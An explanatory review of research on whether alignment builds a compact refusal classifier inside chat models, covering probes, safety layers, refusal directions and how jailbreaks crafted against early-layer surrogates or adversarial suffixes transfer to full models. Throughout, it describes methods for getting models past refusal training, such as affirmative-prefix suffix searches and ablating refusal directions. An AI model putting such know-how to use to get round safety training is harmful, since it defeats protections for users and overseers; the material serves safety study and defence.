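# Surrogate safety classifiers extracted from aligned language models, and the transfer of jailbreak attacks

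## Refusal, jailbreaks and stand-in models

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. This training is part of alignment, and a jailbreak is an input that makes an aligned model comply with a request it learned to refuse. In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) argue that alignment builds a compact safety classifier into the model, a component responsible for the choice between refusal and compliance. They also argue that researchers can approximate this classifier with the model's early layers plus a small trained output, and they call the approximation a surrogate classifier. If they are right, an input that fools the surrogate should often fool the whole model.

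### From a prompt to an activation

A language model works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Each token has its own number in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial for non-specialists. The model converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token. These new vectors are called activations. If the prompt has *m* tokens and each vector has *d* numbers, the activations at each layer form a table of *m* rows and *d* columns.

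Tokens influence one another through an operation called attention. At each position, the layer compares that position with itself and all earlier ones, converts the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average information from those positions. Hydari and Iqbal work through a three-token prompt, "refund order please". In their invented numbers, the last position puts about 31% of its weight on "refund", 44% on "order" and 25% on itself, so the new vector at "please" includes more information from "order" than from "please". A real model repeats this over many layers, with many attention operations in each. Because no position can use information from later tokens, only the last position has access to the entire prompt.

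The model also starts its answer at the last position. It takes the final-layer activation *h* there, computes *z* = *Wh* + *b*, where *W* has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. No other activation enters the calculation directly. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes *h* as the state that determines the next token, although *h* itself depends on computation across many layers and earlier positions.

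It is less clear how much of the prompt, or of the coming answer, one vector holds. *TokDrift* (2025), which examines how models process code, simply uses the last token's activation as a summary of the sequence. *Future Lens* (2023) tested a similar idea on GPT-J-6B, an older open model, and found that a single activation encodes partial information about tokens beyond the next one. When the prompt ended in a short token, the best method recovered the token after next about 47% of the time.

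Chat software wraps the user's message in a template that ends with markers opening the assistant's turn, so the last prompt token is usually one of these markers. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a paper on defences, inserted such markers partway through harmful answers and found that activations there separated harmful from harmless content much more cleanly than activations at ordinary words of the answer. The last prompt token, where the model sums up the prompt before answering, therefore also seems to be a good place to look for a safety judgement.

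### How training produces refusals

Before alignment, a model has learned only to continue text. Developers typically align it with some mixture of three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it to produce answers that score well on a measure of human preference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The refusal behaviour that results is, to a surprising degree, a habit of beginning an answer in a certain way, since none of these methods writes an explicit rule about refusal into the model.

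In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured how often aligned models begin their answers with stock refusal phrases. On 330 harmful instructions, the aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat began with one of two such phrases 96.1% of the time, and an aligned Gemma model began with one particular phrase 96.7% of the time. The researchers then inserted a refusal phrase at the start of answers from unaligned versions of the two models. With the most effective phrase, the share of harmful answers on this benchmark fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma.

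Qi and colleagues also compared the probabilities that aligned and unaligned models assign to each successive token of a harmful answer, and found that they differed mainly over the first few tokens. Their explanation is that training does little to correct later tokens. People who write training examples hardly ever start a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, and RLHF scores the model's own answers, which soon almost always open with a refusal.

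Those models are old now, and this shallowness seems to depend on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with its own staged method. The staged method suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total. Between positions 20 and 100 of the answer, its average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

A classifier is easier to find when alignment is shallow. If the first token of the answer largely determines whether the model refuses, the decision should be readable from the activation at the last prompt token, at least in the final layer. It could be unreadable or only partly formed in earlier layers.

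### Refusal as a two-way classification

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues treat the aligned model as a classifier that sorts requests into two classes, with refusal as the positive class.

| | The model refuses | The model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | True positive | False negative (a successful jailbreak, if someone built the input to cause it) |
| Harmless request | False positive (over-refusal) | True negative |

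The two kinds of error trade off, since a model that refused everything would never produce a false negative but would be useless. Of the four models in *Targeting Alignment*'s main experiments, Llama 2 was the hardest to jailbreak, but it also wrongly refused the largest share of harmless prompts.

A chat model produces text rather than a class label, so Noirot Ferrand and colleagues use a separate small language model to label each answer as refusal or compliance. They also have the target model choose the most probable token at every step, so that a prompt always gets the same answer and label. Ordinary chat services often pick tokens partly at random, so the model may refuse a borderline prompt on one occasion and answer it on the next. Its decision on such a prompt is therefore a probability rather than a fixed label.

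*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted refusals into 11 groups and compared how a model represents them internally. Refusals based on safety or content policy resembled one another more than they resembled refusals made because the model lacked an ability or the request was unclear. A classifier trained on harmful and harmless prompts therefore learns about only one family of refusals, though it is the one that matters for jailbreaks.

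### Kinds of access, and linear probes

Attackers and testers are limited by what they can see of a system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge and may only be able to send inputs and read outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Testers study white-box attackers because they represent the worst case, though they are often unrealistic.

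Under NIST's wording, an attacker who has downloaded a model's weights but never seen its training data is a gray-box attacker. Jailbreak researchers usually call this white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the weights and can read every activation. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues use the term this way.

Access to activations makes linear probes possible. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced them as a tool for finding out what the individual layers of a network do. The researcher leaves the network unchanged, runs labelled examples through it, records the activations at one layer, and trains a very simple classifier to predict the labels from them. For a two-way label the probe computes

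*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the activation, *w* holds one learned weight for each number in *h*, *b* is a learned constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose *h* = (1.0, 0.5), *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1. The sum is 0.5 and *p* is about 0.62, so with a cut-off at 0.5 the probe predicts a refusal.

The probe is deliberately simple because a more powerful classifier could learn to solve the task by itself. A linear probe succeeds only if the layer has already placed the two classes on opposite sides of a flat boundary. Researchers often fit one probe after each layer, as *LPASS* (2025) describes, to see where in the network a piece of information becomes readable. In the 2016 experiments, the classes became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers. However, a probe can also detect information that the network doesn't use in its later computation.

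A probe on its own is also a poor tool for finding jailbreaks, because its input is an activation and a user of a chat model can supply only tokens. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues therefore keep the probe attached to the layers beneath it, which gives them a small classifier that takes a prompt and outputs a prediction.

### Attacking a stand-in

The practice of attacking one model to defeat another is older than chat models. It arose because an attacker without a neural network's weights can't calculate its gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change in output for a small change in input. An attacker who has the weights can use the gradient to search for inputs that the network gets wrong.

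In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (posted online in 2017, though the work is older), Biggio, Corona and colleagues studied attacks on programs that detect malware in PDF files. Their attacker with limited knowledge knows what kind of classifier the target is but has neither the trained classifier nor its training data. This attacker collects similar data, trains a surrogate on it, preferably with labels obtained from the target, and searches for inputs that the surrogate misclassifies. They warned that the search can move into regions with little training data, where an input that fools a classifier's scoring function may not evade the real classifier.

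Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that the method worked on a commercial service when the attacker could see only the labels it returned. They trained a local substitute on those labels and altered images until the substitute misclassified them. A network hosted by MetaMind then misclassified 84.24% of the altered images. The researchers attributed this to the two models' similar decision boundaries and found that the models' gradients were correlated. They attacked only models created for their own account and informed the companies concerned.

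This carrying-over of errors is called transferability. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) found that it was common but varied widely. On handwritten digits, a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) misclassified 91.43% of the samples built against a logistic regression model. Deep neural networks were the most resistant in this comparison across types of model, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27%. They were more vulnerable to samples built against other deep networks, which misled them at least 49% of the time in a separate test where the networks were trained on different portions of the data. Patrick McDaniel co-wrote both of these papers and *Targeting Alignment*.

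Chat models posed a new difficulty because whether a model complies is not a quantity with a gradient. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Andy Zou, Zifan Wang, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, used the probability of an affirmative response as a proxy. Its method searches automatically for text to append to a harmful request that makes such a response as probable as possible. In practice, attacks of this type fix in advance a short opening in which the model agrees to help, and the search tries to raise the probability of that exact string, which does have a gradient.

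Qi and colleagues later argued that the proxy works because alignment is shallow, meaning that training does little to steer an answer back to refusal once it has opened with agreement. The proxy is still a crude target, since a more deeply aligned model could open with agreement and then refuse. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues raise a different objection, that there are endlessly many ways to comply, so a search for one opening misses inputs that would have led to others.

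The 2023 attack also transferred. The researchers developed the appended text on two sizes of Vicuna, an open model, and it also drew objectionable answers from ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, they had been working on an open model from Meta when Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT, and the result surprised them. Fredrikson concluded that people can attack a very large closed model by studying smaller, freely available ones.

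In each of these cases the stand-in is a separate model, which is useful because the target's weights are unavailable. The surrogate in *Targeting Alignment* instead consists of the target's own first layers, with their weights unchanged, and a linear probe on top. Building it requires the target's weights, so the method gives no new way to attack a closed model, and Noirot Ferrand and colleagues limit their claim to white-box access.

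A surrogate can be useful even to an attacker who already has the full model. Part of the appeal is that a surrogate with half the layers needs roughly half the memory. Malware research suggests another advantage. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey, points out that even an attacker who knows the trained classifier may get poor results by attacking it directly, and may do better against a surrogate with a smoother objective. The surrogate safety classifier offers something similar, because the attack can target a single number, the predicted probability of refusal, instead of a fixed affirmative opening. This makes successful attacks harder to interpret, since they might succeed because the surrogate contains the part of the model that determines refusal, or only because it gives the search an easier target.

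## The case that alignment builds a compact safety classifier

Because the opening of an answer usually reveals a refusal, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues assume that the final-layer activation at the last prompt token, which produces the answer's first token, already determines whether the model refuses or complies. If so, some function must map that activation to one of two labels, refusal or compliance. That function and the layers that compute the activation together form a classifier inside the model.

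The inference is hard to dispute if the assumption holds, but so far it proves little. Any deterministic system with two possible outcomes sorts its inputs into two classes, and doing so might take the entire model. The claim only becomes interesting if the classifier is also supposed to be compact, meaning a fraction of the model is enough to reproduce the decision.

The assumption is also a simplification. The model computes each new token of the answer using activations that every layer has stored for the earlier tokens, so it could open neutrally and refuse two sentences later. This seems to have been uncommon in models of the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generation. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, generated only the first 4 to 8 tokens of an answer to check whether one of their four models was inclined to refuse.

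### How far apart the two classes lie

Even if the last activation settles the matter, the decision may have formed much earlier. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues looked for it by measuring how well the activations at each layer separate the two classes of prompt. Their measure is the silhouette score, a standard tool for judging clusters. For an activation *i*, let *a*(*i*) be its average distance to the other activations in its own class and *b*(*i*) its average distance to those in the other class. Then

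*s*(*i*) = (*b*(*i*) − *a*(*i*)) / max(*a*(*i*), *b*(*i*))

If the average distance is 2 within the class and 3 to the other class, the score is (3 − 2)/3, or about 0.33. Scores run from −1 to 1. A score near 0 means the classes overlap, and a negative score means the activation lies closer to the other class than to its own. The layer's score is the average over all activations. By a common rule of thumb, an average above 0.5 indicates reasonably clear groups and one below 0.25 indicates little or no grouping.

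Unlike a probe, the silhouette score involves no training, so its result can't be attributed to a classifier that learned the task by itself. The score peaked in the inner layers and then fell towards the output, although one might expect the classes to keep separating until the model's decision is fixed. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues attribute the fall to the later layers serving other tasks. For example, once the decision to comply is fixed, the model still has to generate the content of its answer.

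The formula shows how this could happen without any loss of safety information. Suppose the later layers add information about the content of the answer that is unrelated to the two classes, adding 12 to every squared distance in the example above. The distance within the class grows from 2 to √(4 + 12) = 4, and the distance to the other class grows from 3 to √(9 + 12), or about 4.58. The score drops from 0.33 to 0.13. A linear probe could still separate the classes, but the difference between them is now a smaller part of the difference between any two prompts. The peak therefore marks the layers where the distinction is most prominent, and the distinction may still be present in other layers.

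Two of Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In their data, the meaning of a harmless prompt strongly affected the activations only in the later layers. They also built a hybrid from the first half of the unaligned Llama-3-8B base model's layers and the second half of the aligned Llama-3-8B-Instruct's. The hybrid answered questions more logically than the base model but still didn't refuse malicious ones. The aligned later layers are evidently not enough for refusal on their own, but they may still be necessary, since the base model's early layers perhaps never produced the signal that the later ones needed.

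### Safety layers

Li and colleagues looked for where in a model malicious prompts first become distinguishable from harmless ones. They placed every question in the same template, so the last token was always the same, and so was the vector entering the first layer at that position. Any later difference at that position had to come from the layers.

Li and colleagues measured the difference with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For each of four aligned models, they drew 500 random pairs of harmless questions and 500 mixed pairs, each with one harmless and one malicious question. In the first few layers, the mixed pairs were no less similar than the harmless pairs. A gap opened somewhere in the middle layers, widened quickly and then levelled off. Three of the models had public base versions, and none of these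 showed a noticeable gap at any layer. They concluded that alignment creates the gap, and they called the layers responsible for it safety layers. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) repeated the comparison and found the same pattern in all the aligned models it examined, including the lack of separation in the lowest layers.

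A gap in similarity is only a correlation, so Li and colleagues also intervened on the layers. They slightly strengthened or weakened the weights in a band of layers and counted how many harmless questions with dangerous-sounding verbs the model then refused. They counted these over-refusals because the models answered too few malicious questions for that number to change much as the band grew or shrank. Unmodified, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 169 of 721 harmless questions. It refused 297 when they strengthened layers 6 to 14, but only 189 when they also strengthened layer 5, so by this measure the safety layers are layers 6 to 14 of the model's 32.

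The best evidence that these layers matter comes from further training, which tends to weaken a model's refusals even when the new data are harmless. Training on harmless data raised the share of malicious questions that the four models would answer by an average of 25.5 percentage points, but by only 3.5 points when Li and colleagues froze the safety layers. Freezing a different contiguous block of layers gave no such protection, and neither did freezing the scattered neurons that earlier work had identified as critical to safety.

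However, when the training data included a substantial share of malicious examples, Llama 2 still answered 68.3% of malicious questions with its safety layers held fixed during training, compared with 93.5% without that protection. Changes elsewhere in the model can therefore undo much of what the safety layers contribute, which suggests that the rest of the model also matters for refusal.

Researchers also disagree about where the safety layers are. Li and colleagues mention concurrent work by Zhao and others, who removed layers one after another, checked for a loss of safety, and found an entirely different set of layers for Llama 2. Both studies suggest that some layers matter much more to refusal than others, but "safety layer" seems to mean something different in each.

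### What alignment adds

Alignment may build less of the classifier than the hypothesis claims. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, found that models can recognise harmful requests before alignment. They took last-position activations from every layer of models in five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and trained a linear classifier and a small 100-neuron network on them. Accuracy passed 95% after the first few layers. The classifiers did about as well on base models as on aligned ones, so Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn ethical concepts from ordinary text during pre-training.

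The accuracy may overstate how well the classifiers detect malicious intent. The malicious prompts came from published benchmarks, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the harmless ones, so the classifiers could have picked up differences in style or topic. Zhou and colleagues take the classifiers' near-random accuracy before the first layer as a sign that they weren't simply overfitting. But in chat format the last token is the same for every prompt, so its initial vector contains nothing a classifier could use. Accuracy before the first layer would therefore have been near random even if the later layers had encoded only style.

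This appears to conflict with Li and colleagues, who saw no gap in base models, but the two methods measure different things. Suppose two activations each contain 1,000 numbers, all equal to 1, except that one activation has −1 in a single place. Their cosine similarity is 0.998, which makes them look almost identical, but a linear probe that reads that one place can always tell them apart. It seems likely that base models represent harmfulness in a small part of the activation and that alignment enlarges this part until it affects the overall angle. Neither group tested this explanation directly.

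Zhou and colleagues found a pattern in the middle layers of aligned models that the base models lacked. They used the logit lens, which passes intermediate activations through the model's own output step to show which tokens it would produce if it stopped there. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, activations from about layer 16 to layer 24 gave tokens with a negative or refusing tone for malicious prompts and a positive tone for harmless ones. These layers come just after the safety layers that Li and colleagues located in the same model, as one would expect if the model first detects a harmful request and then prepares a refusal.

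Models that made this association more consistently were also harder to jailbreak. Zhou and colleagues scored seven chat models from 0 to 1 on how often different malicious prompts led to the same intermediate tokens. Llama-2-13B-Chat scored 0.81 and complied with about 1% of jailbreak prompts, while Vicuna-7B scored 0.25 and complied with 65%. The correlation between consistency and jailbreak success was −0.81, though the sample is small and the models differ in many other ways. Zhou and colleagues also report that simple classifiers could still recognise jailbreak prompts in the early layers, and that the disturbance from jailbreaks appeared in the middle layers, where the refusing tone became ambiguous.

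On this account, a model learns to recognize harm in pre-training, and alignment connects that recognition to refusal. This is compatible with the hypothesis of Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, because their safety classifier is the whole path from prompt to decision, whichever stage of training produced each part. But it affects how small a good surrogate can be, because the first few layers may detect harmful requests well and still leave out the step that jailbreaks act on.

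Another result also suggests that alignment makes a simple change, but much of the change it found is at the output end of the model, which a surrogate made of early layers leaves out. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) isolated the part of alignment that consists of shallow changes to the final choice of tokens. This part accounted for a large share of alignment, especially in safety and detoxification, though tasks that needed reasoning relied on deeper changes. The researchers could also extract this part from a smaller model and use it to align a larger one. A simple change to token selection is what one would expect if the base model already recognised harmful requests.

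*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) also found that safety training created a measurable separation between harmful and harmless content, based on 14 model configurations from four families, including base models and models with altered safety training. Some alterations collapsed or rotated the separation, but others left it intact, and a tool that relied on it classified only 10 of the 14 configurations correctly. Well-separated activations are therefore an unreliable sign that a model's safety training is still in place.

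### A single direction

The decision may lie along a single direction within an activation vector, meaning a fixed pattern of change across all its numbers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Intervening on it made the models comply with harmful requests in one case and refuse harmless ones in the other.

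This is causal evidence, because an intervention that changes the model's behaviour must have affected something the behaviour depends on. Silhouette scores and probes can't provide such evidence. The finding held both for models aligned by imitating examples and for models aligned with human preferences, so it doesn't seem to be specific to one training method.

If refusal depends largely on one quantity, a surrogate classifier needs only enough layers to compute that quantity and a simple way to read it. The weights of a linear probe also define a direction, but a probe trained to predict refusal may not learn the same direction that Arditi and colleagues found.

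*Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, 2026) likewise traces the separation of safe from unsafe concepts to one direction. Other researchers have since found several directions that can control refusal (surveyed in *Minionese*, 2026). *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* takes a position in between. Its 11 groups of refusals had distinct directions, but steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, apparently because the groups have a common core.

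### Defining and building a candidate

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues turn the hypothesis into a requirement that one can test. Let *f*(*x*) be the full model's answer to a prompt *x*, and let *R* be a rule that reads the answer and returns 1 for a refusal and 0 for compliance. Let *f*ₛ be the computation carried out by some subset *S* of the model, and let *C* be a classification head, a small trained component that turns the result into a label. The subset and the head together reproduce the safety classifier if

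*C*(*f*ₛ(*x*)) = *R*(*f*(*x*))

for the prompts that the model may receive. The whole model trivially qualifies as its own subset, so the interest lies in how small *S* can be. Nobody can check the equation on every possible prompt, and a real surrogate satisfies it only some of the time, which is why researchers have to measure agreement on test prompts.

A model with 32 layers has more than four billion possible subsets of whole layers, far too many to try. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues consider only subsets of consecutive layers that start at the first layer, which reduces the number to 32. The candidate that ends at layer 16 has a candidate size of 50%.

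A candidate has to start at the first layer because each layer works on the output of the one before. A block that began at layer 10 would need activations from the first nine layers, so it couldn't take a prompt as input, and an attack needs a classifier that can. As a result, candidate size can overstate how much of the model is devoted to safety. If Li and colleagues are right about Llama 2, a candidate that includes all of the safety layers must use a little under half of the model, even though those layers make up little more than a quarter of it.

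Considering only complete early layers may also miss a better solution. A safety classifier could consist of a few components scattered across the model, with most of each layer doing unrelated computation. A candidate made of whole early layers would include that unrelated computation and miss any classifier components near the output. If it performs well, the early layers are sufficient to predict refusal, but a smaller subset of the model might be too.

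The head is linear for much the same reason that probes are. In Llama-2-7B, an activation contains 4,096 numbers, so the head has 4,097 learned values (one weight for each number plus a constant), while the whole model has nearly seven billion. If such a small head predicts refusals accurately, the layers have done most of the classification. But a layer may contain the decision in a form that no flat boundary can separate, and a linear head would then make the candidate look worse than it is.

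Noirot Ferrand and colleagues train a head using the model's own decisions as labels, including its mistakes. If the model refuses "How to kill the process", an ordinary question about computers, the correct label is refusal, although a human judge would call the question harmless. If a jailbreak succeeds, the correct label is compliance, however harmful the request. Training on human judgements would produce a detector of harmful requests. It might be more accurate than the model, but it would differ from the model on the inputs that matter here, the ones the model gets wrong. Attacking the detector would mean finding harmful requests that it classifies as harmless, which the model might easily refuse.

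This choice makes the surrogate depend on the rule *R*. When the language model that labels the answers mislabels an evasive or half-helpful one, the head learns from a label that doesn't match the target's decision.

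## The case that a readable refusal signal is not the mechanism of refusal

A surrogate can agree with the full model on every test prompt and still depend on a signal that plays no part in the model's decision. Suppose harmful requests tend to share a style of wording, the early layers encode that style, and later layers determine whether to refuse without using it. A classification head that reads the style would predict refusals well, but an attack on the surrogate would change only the style, and the full model would still refuse. Attacks transfer only if the model also uses the surrogate's signal, or if the attack happens to change the signal the model does use.

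### Readable is not the same as used

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed control tasks as a way to check whether a probe has simply learned its task by itself. In the real task, a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary receives a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs, so the probe can succeed only by memorising words. They define

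selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. This is a good reason to use linear heads, as Noirot Ferrand and colleagues do.

Hewitt and Liang also found that probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4 points), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words. Accuracy alone can therefore mislead a researcher about which layer best represents a property. Choosing a candidate size by comparing heads at different layers carries the same risk.

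Control tasks have problems too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a control task ranked its own probing method as the least selective, while another of its tests suggested the opposite. Control tasks are also poorly suited to refusal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes the method more generally as giving inputs random labels. If every prompt has its own random label, no probe can beat chance on new prompts. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found this on toy problems, where accuracy on a two-way task stayed between 49.8% and 50.2% with shuffled labels, while the real probes reached almost 100%. A surrogate that predicts refusals on unseen prompts would pass this check almost automatically. The greater danger is that it has learned a shortcut, such as topic or writing style, which random labels don't test for.

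Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it to refuse. The best evidence that it does comes from experiments in which researchers altered the signal and saw the behaviour change, as Arditi and colleagues did with their single refusal direction. Such interventions need controls too. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a study of mostly small models, the independent researcher Kwon (2026) tried to restore refusals that an attack had suppressed. Replacing the model's internal state at the start of the answer with the average state from harmful prompts restored refusal every time, but so did using the average state from harmless prompts, because the replacement itself disrupted the attack.

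Kwon got stronger evidence from a more careful version of the experiment, which added only the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. The model refused 48% of the attacked requests, compared with an average of 14% for random directions of the same size. The readable signal evidently affects refusal. But an experiment on one direction doesn't establish that a particular surrogate's head uses that direction, so someone has to test each surrogate separately.

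### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

*Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but*, a 2025 ICLR workshop paper, reports that even plain language models detect unsafe prompts and may answer them anyway. A probe could therefore detect such prompts almost perfectly and still predict poorly whether the model will refuse.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for signals of harmfulness and refusal at two places in the prompt, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing markers. Because harm and refusal usually go together, the researchers concentrated on the exceptions, which were harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, the activations for these exceptions were closer to those for other requests of the same kind,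 harmful or harmless, but at the end of the template they were closer to those for requests that got the same response.

The closing markers seem to affect the decision itself. Without them, Llama-3-Instruct-8B refused 58.9% of harmful requests, down from 96.0%. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, activations at the last marker grouped by whether the model refused from early layers onwards, but in Llama 2 they did so only in later layers. This suggests that a Llama 2 surrogate would need a larger share of the model.

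Grouping is again only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues designed a test where the two signals should have opposite effects. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, the model normally answered "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction seems to alter the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction seems to make a negative reply more likely whatever the question.

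In this study, some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. A surrogate that had learned to detect harm would wrongly predict refusal for these jailbreaks. Attempts to persuade the model sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal as well.

However, distinct signals can still depend on each other. Pushing harmless requests along the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, although the effect was much weaker in the other two models. This suggests that harmfulness is an input to the decision to refuse. Kwon reached a similar view after retracting an earlier claim that refusal relies on a separate feature. That claim was based on a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between a harm direction and a refusal direction, and Kwon attributed the low figure to harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

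When Kwon varied harm and alarming vocabulary separately, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every harmful request, with or without the alarming words. It also refused 59% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with 8% of ordinary harmless prompts, though the two sets of prompts came from different datasets. Zhao and colleagues also report a similarity of about 0.1, for Llama 2. They too used harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so the same problem may affect their figure, but it wouldn't explain the result of their "Certainly" or "No" test.

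Noirot Ferrand and colleagues train their heads on the model's actual decisions, at the last prompt token, where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal. This is the right choice, but it may not be enough to separate refusal from harm. Suppose that out of 1,000 prompts, 950 are harmful requests that the model refuses or harmless ones that it answers, and the other 50 are jailbreaks or over-refusals. A perfect detector of harm would match the model's decisions 95% of the time, but it would be wrong on all 50 jailbreaks and over-refusals, the cases that matter most. Training a head on such prompts therefore does little to make it learn refusal instead of harm.

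### Several directions

The evidence for a single refusal direction has also come under pressure. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation, whereas earlier work had taken the difference between average activations. They looked for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. Given perpendicular directions *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, such a region contains every combination

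*r* = λ₁*b*₁ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. They call this a concept cone. They found refusal cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The directions became less reliable as they added dimensions, though larger models seemed to support larger cones.

A cone doesn't prove that there are several mechanisms, because different directions could feed the same later computation. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular directions, the other also weakened in later layers. They therefore also required that removing either direction leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this condition approximately and still affected refusal. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, removing four of them together suppressed refusal more than removing the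 usual single direction did. They acknowledge that they optimised all the directions towards the same target answers, which may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

A linear head can add the contributions of several directions, but it might learn to use only some of them. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of two signals exceeds 0.5, and both signals are 1 for ordinary harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. A head that uses only the first signal agrees with the model on every ordinary prompt. But an attack on the surrogate might reduce the first signal to 0 and leave the second at 1, and the model would still refuse.

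How often this happens depends on whether the additional directions affect whether the model refuses or only how it refuses. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found two directions about 75 degrees apart in Gemma 2 9B, each linked to a different category of refusal. Moderate steering along one of them changed the vocabulary of a refusal without changing the decision. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unclear or beyond their abilities.

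On this evidence, one direction accounts for much of the refusal that jailbreaks target, and many of the other directions relate to style or to different reasons for declining. But the independent directions found by Wollschläger and colleagues changed responses to harmful requests, so a surrogate could still miss part of the refusal decision.

### Decisions made while the model writes

A surrogate reads the last token of the prompt, but computation after that token can also determine whether the model refuses. The attack in Kwon's study acts only on the answer, so the prompt's activations stay the same. Yet Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 3%. A surrogate would have predicted refusal for every request and been wrong on 97% of them. The attack also worked on larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, though less completely.

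Kwon located the failure near the beginning of the answer. Restoring the harm signal over the first half of a short stretch of the answer brought refusals back to 42%, about as many as restoring it throughout. Restoring it over the second half brought back only 6%, even at double strength. This fits Qi and colleagues' account of shallow alignment, but Kwon explains it by the general tendency of language models to continue a text as it began. Blocking the opening's influence on the tokens soon after it reduced harmful content from 64% to 25% of answers even in a base model, which has no safety training to restore. The attack seems to work mostly through this tendency, with alignment contributing a little.

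A defender of the surrogate can reply that this attack falls outside the claim, because Noirot Ferrand and colleagues study changes to the prompt. That seems fair, but it narrows the hypothesis. The signal at the last prompt token determines how an undisturbed answer is likely to start, but later text can override it.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering pose a harder problem because they normally produce this extra text. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts to four open reasoning models. For each prompt, they generated five passages of reasoning and five answers from each passage, and scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If one passage always leads to 0 and another always leads to 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 across both sets of answers but zero within each set.

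In all four models, holding the reasoning fixed greatly reduced the variation. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation within a passage was only 0.003. Every run of a prompt starts from the same activations at the last prompt token, so those activations can't explain why one run ends in refusal and another in compliance. They can still determine the outcome in clearer cases, and some prompts led to refusal in every run.

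Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked at 32 prompts per model whose outcome depended on the reasoning. In a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1 model, the first sentence of reasoning often determined the outcome. Two opening sentences with almost the same meaning could produce average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome emerged more gradually.

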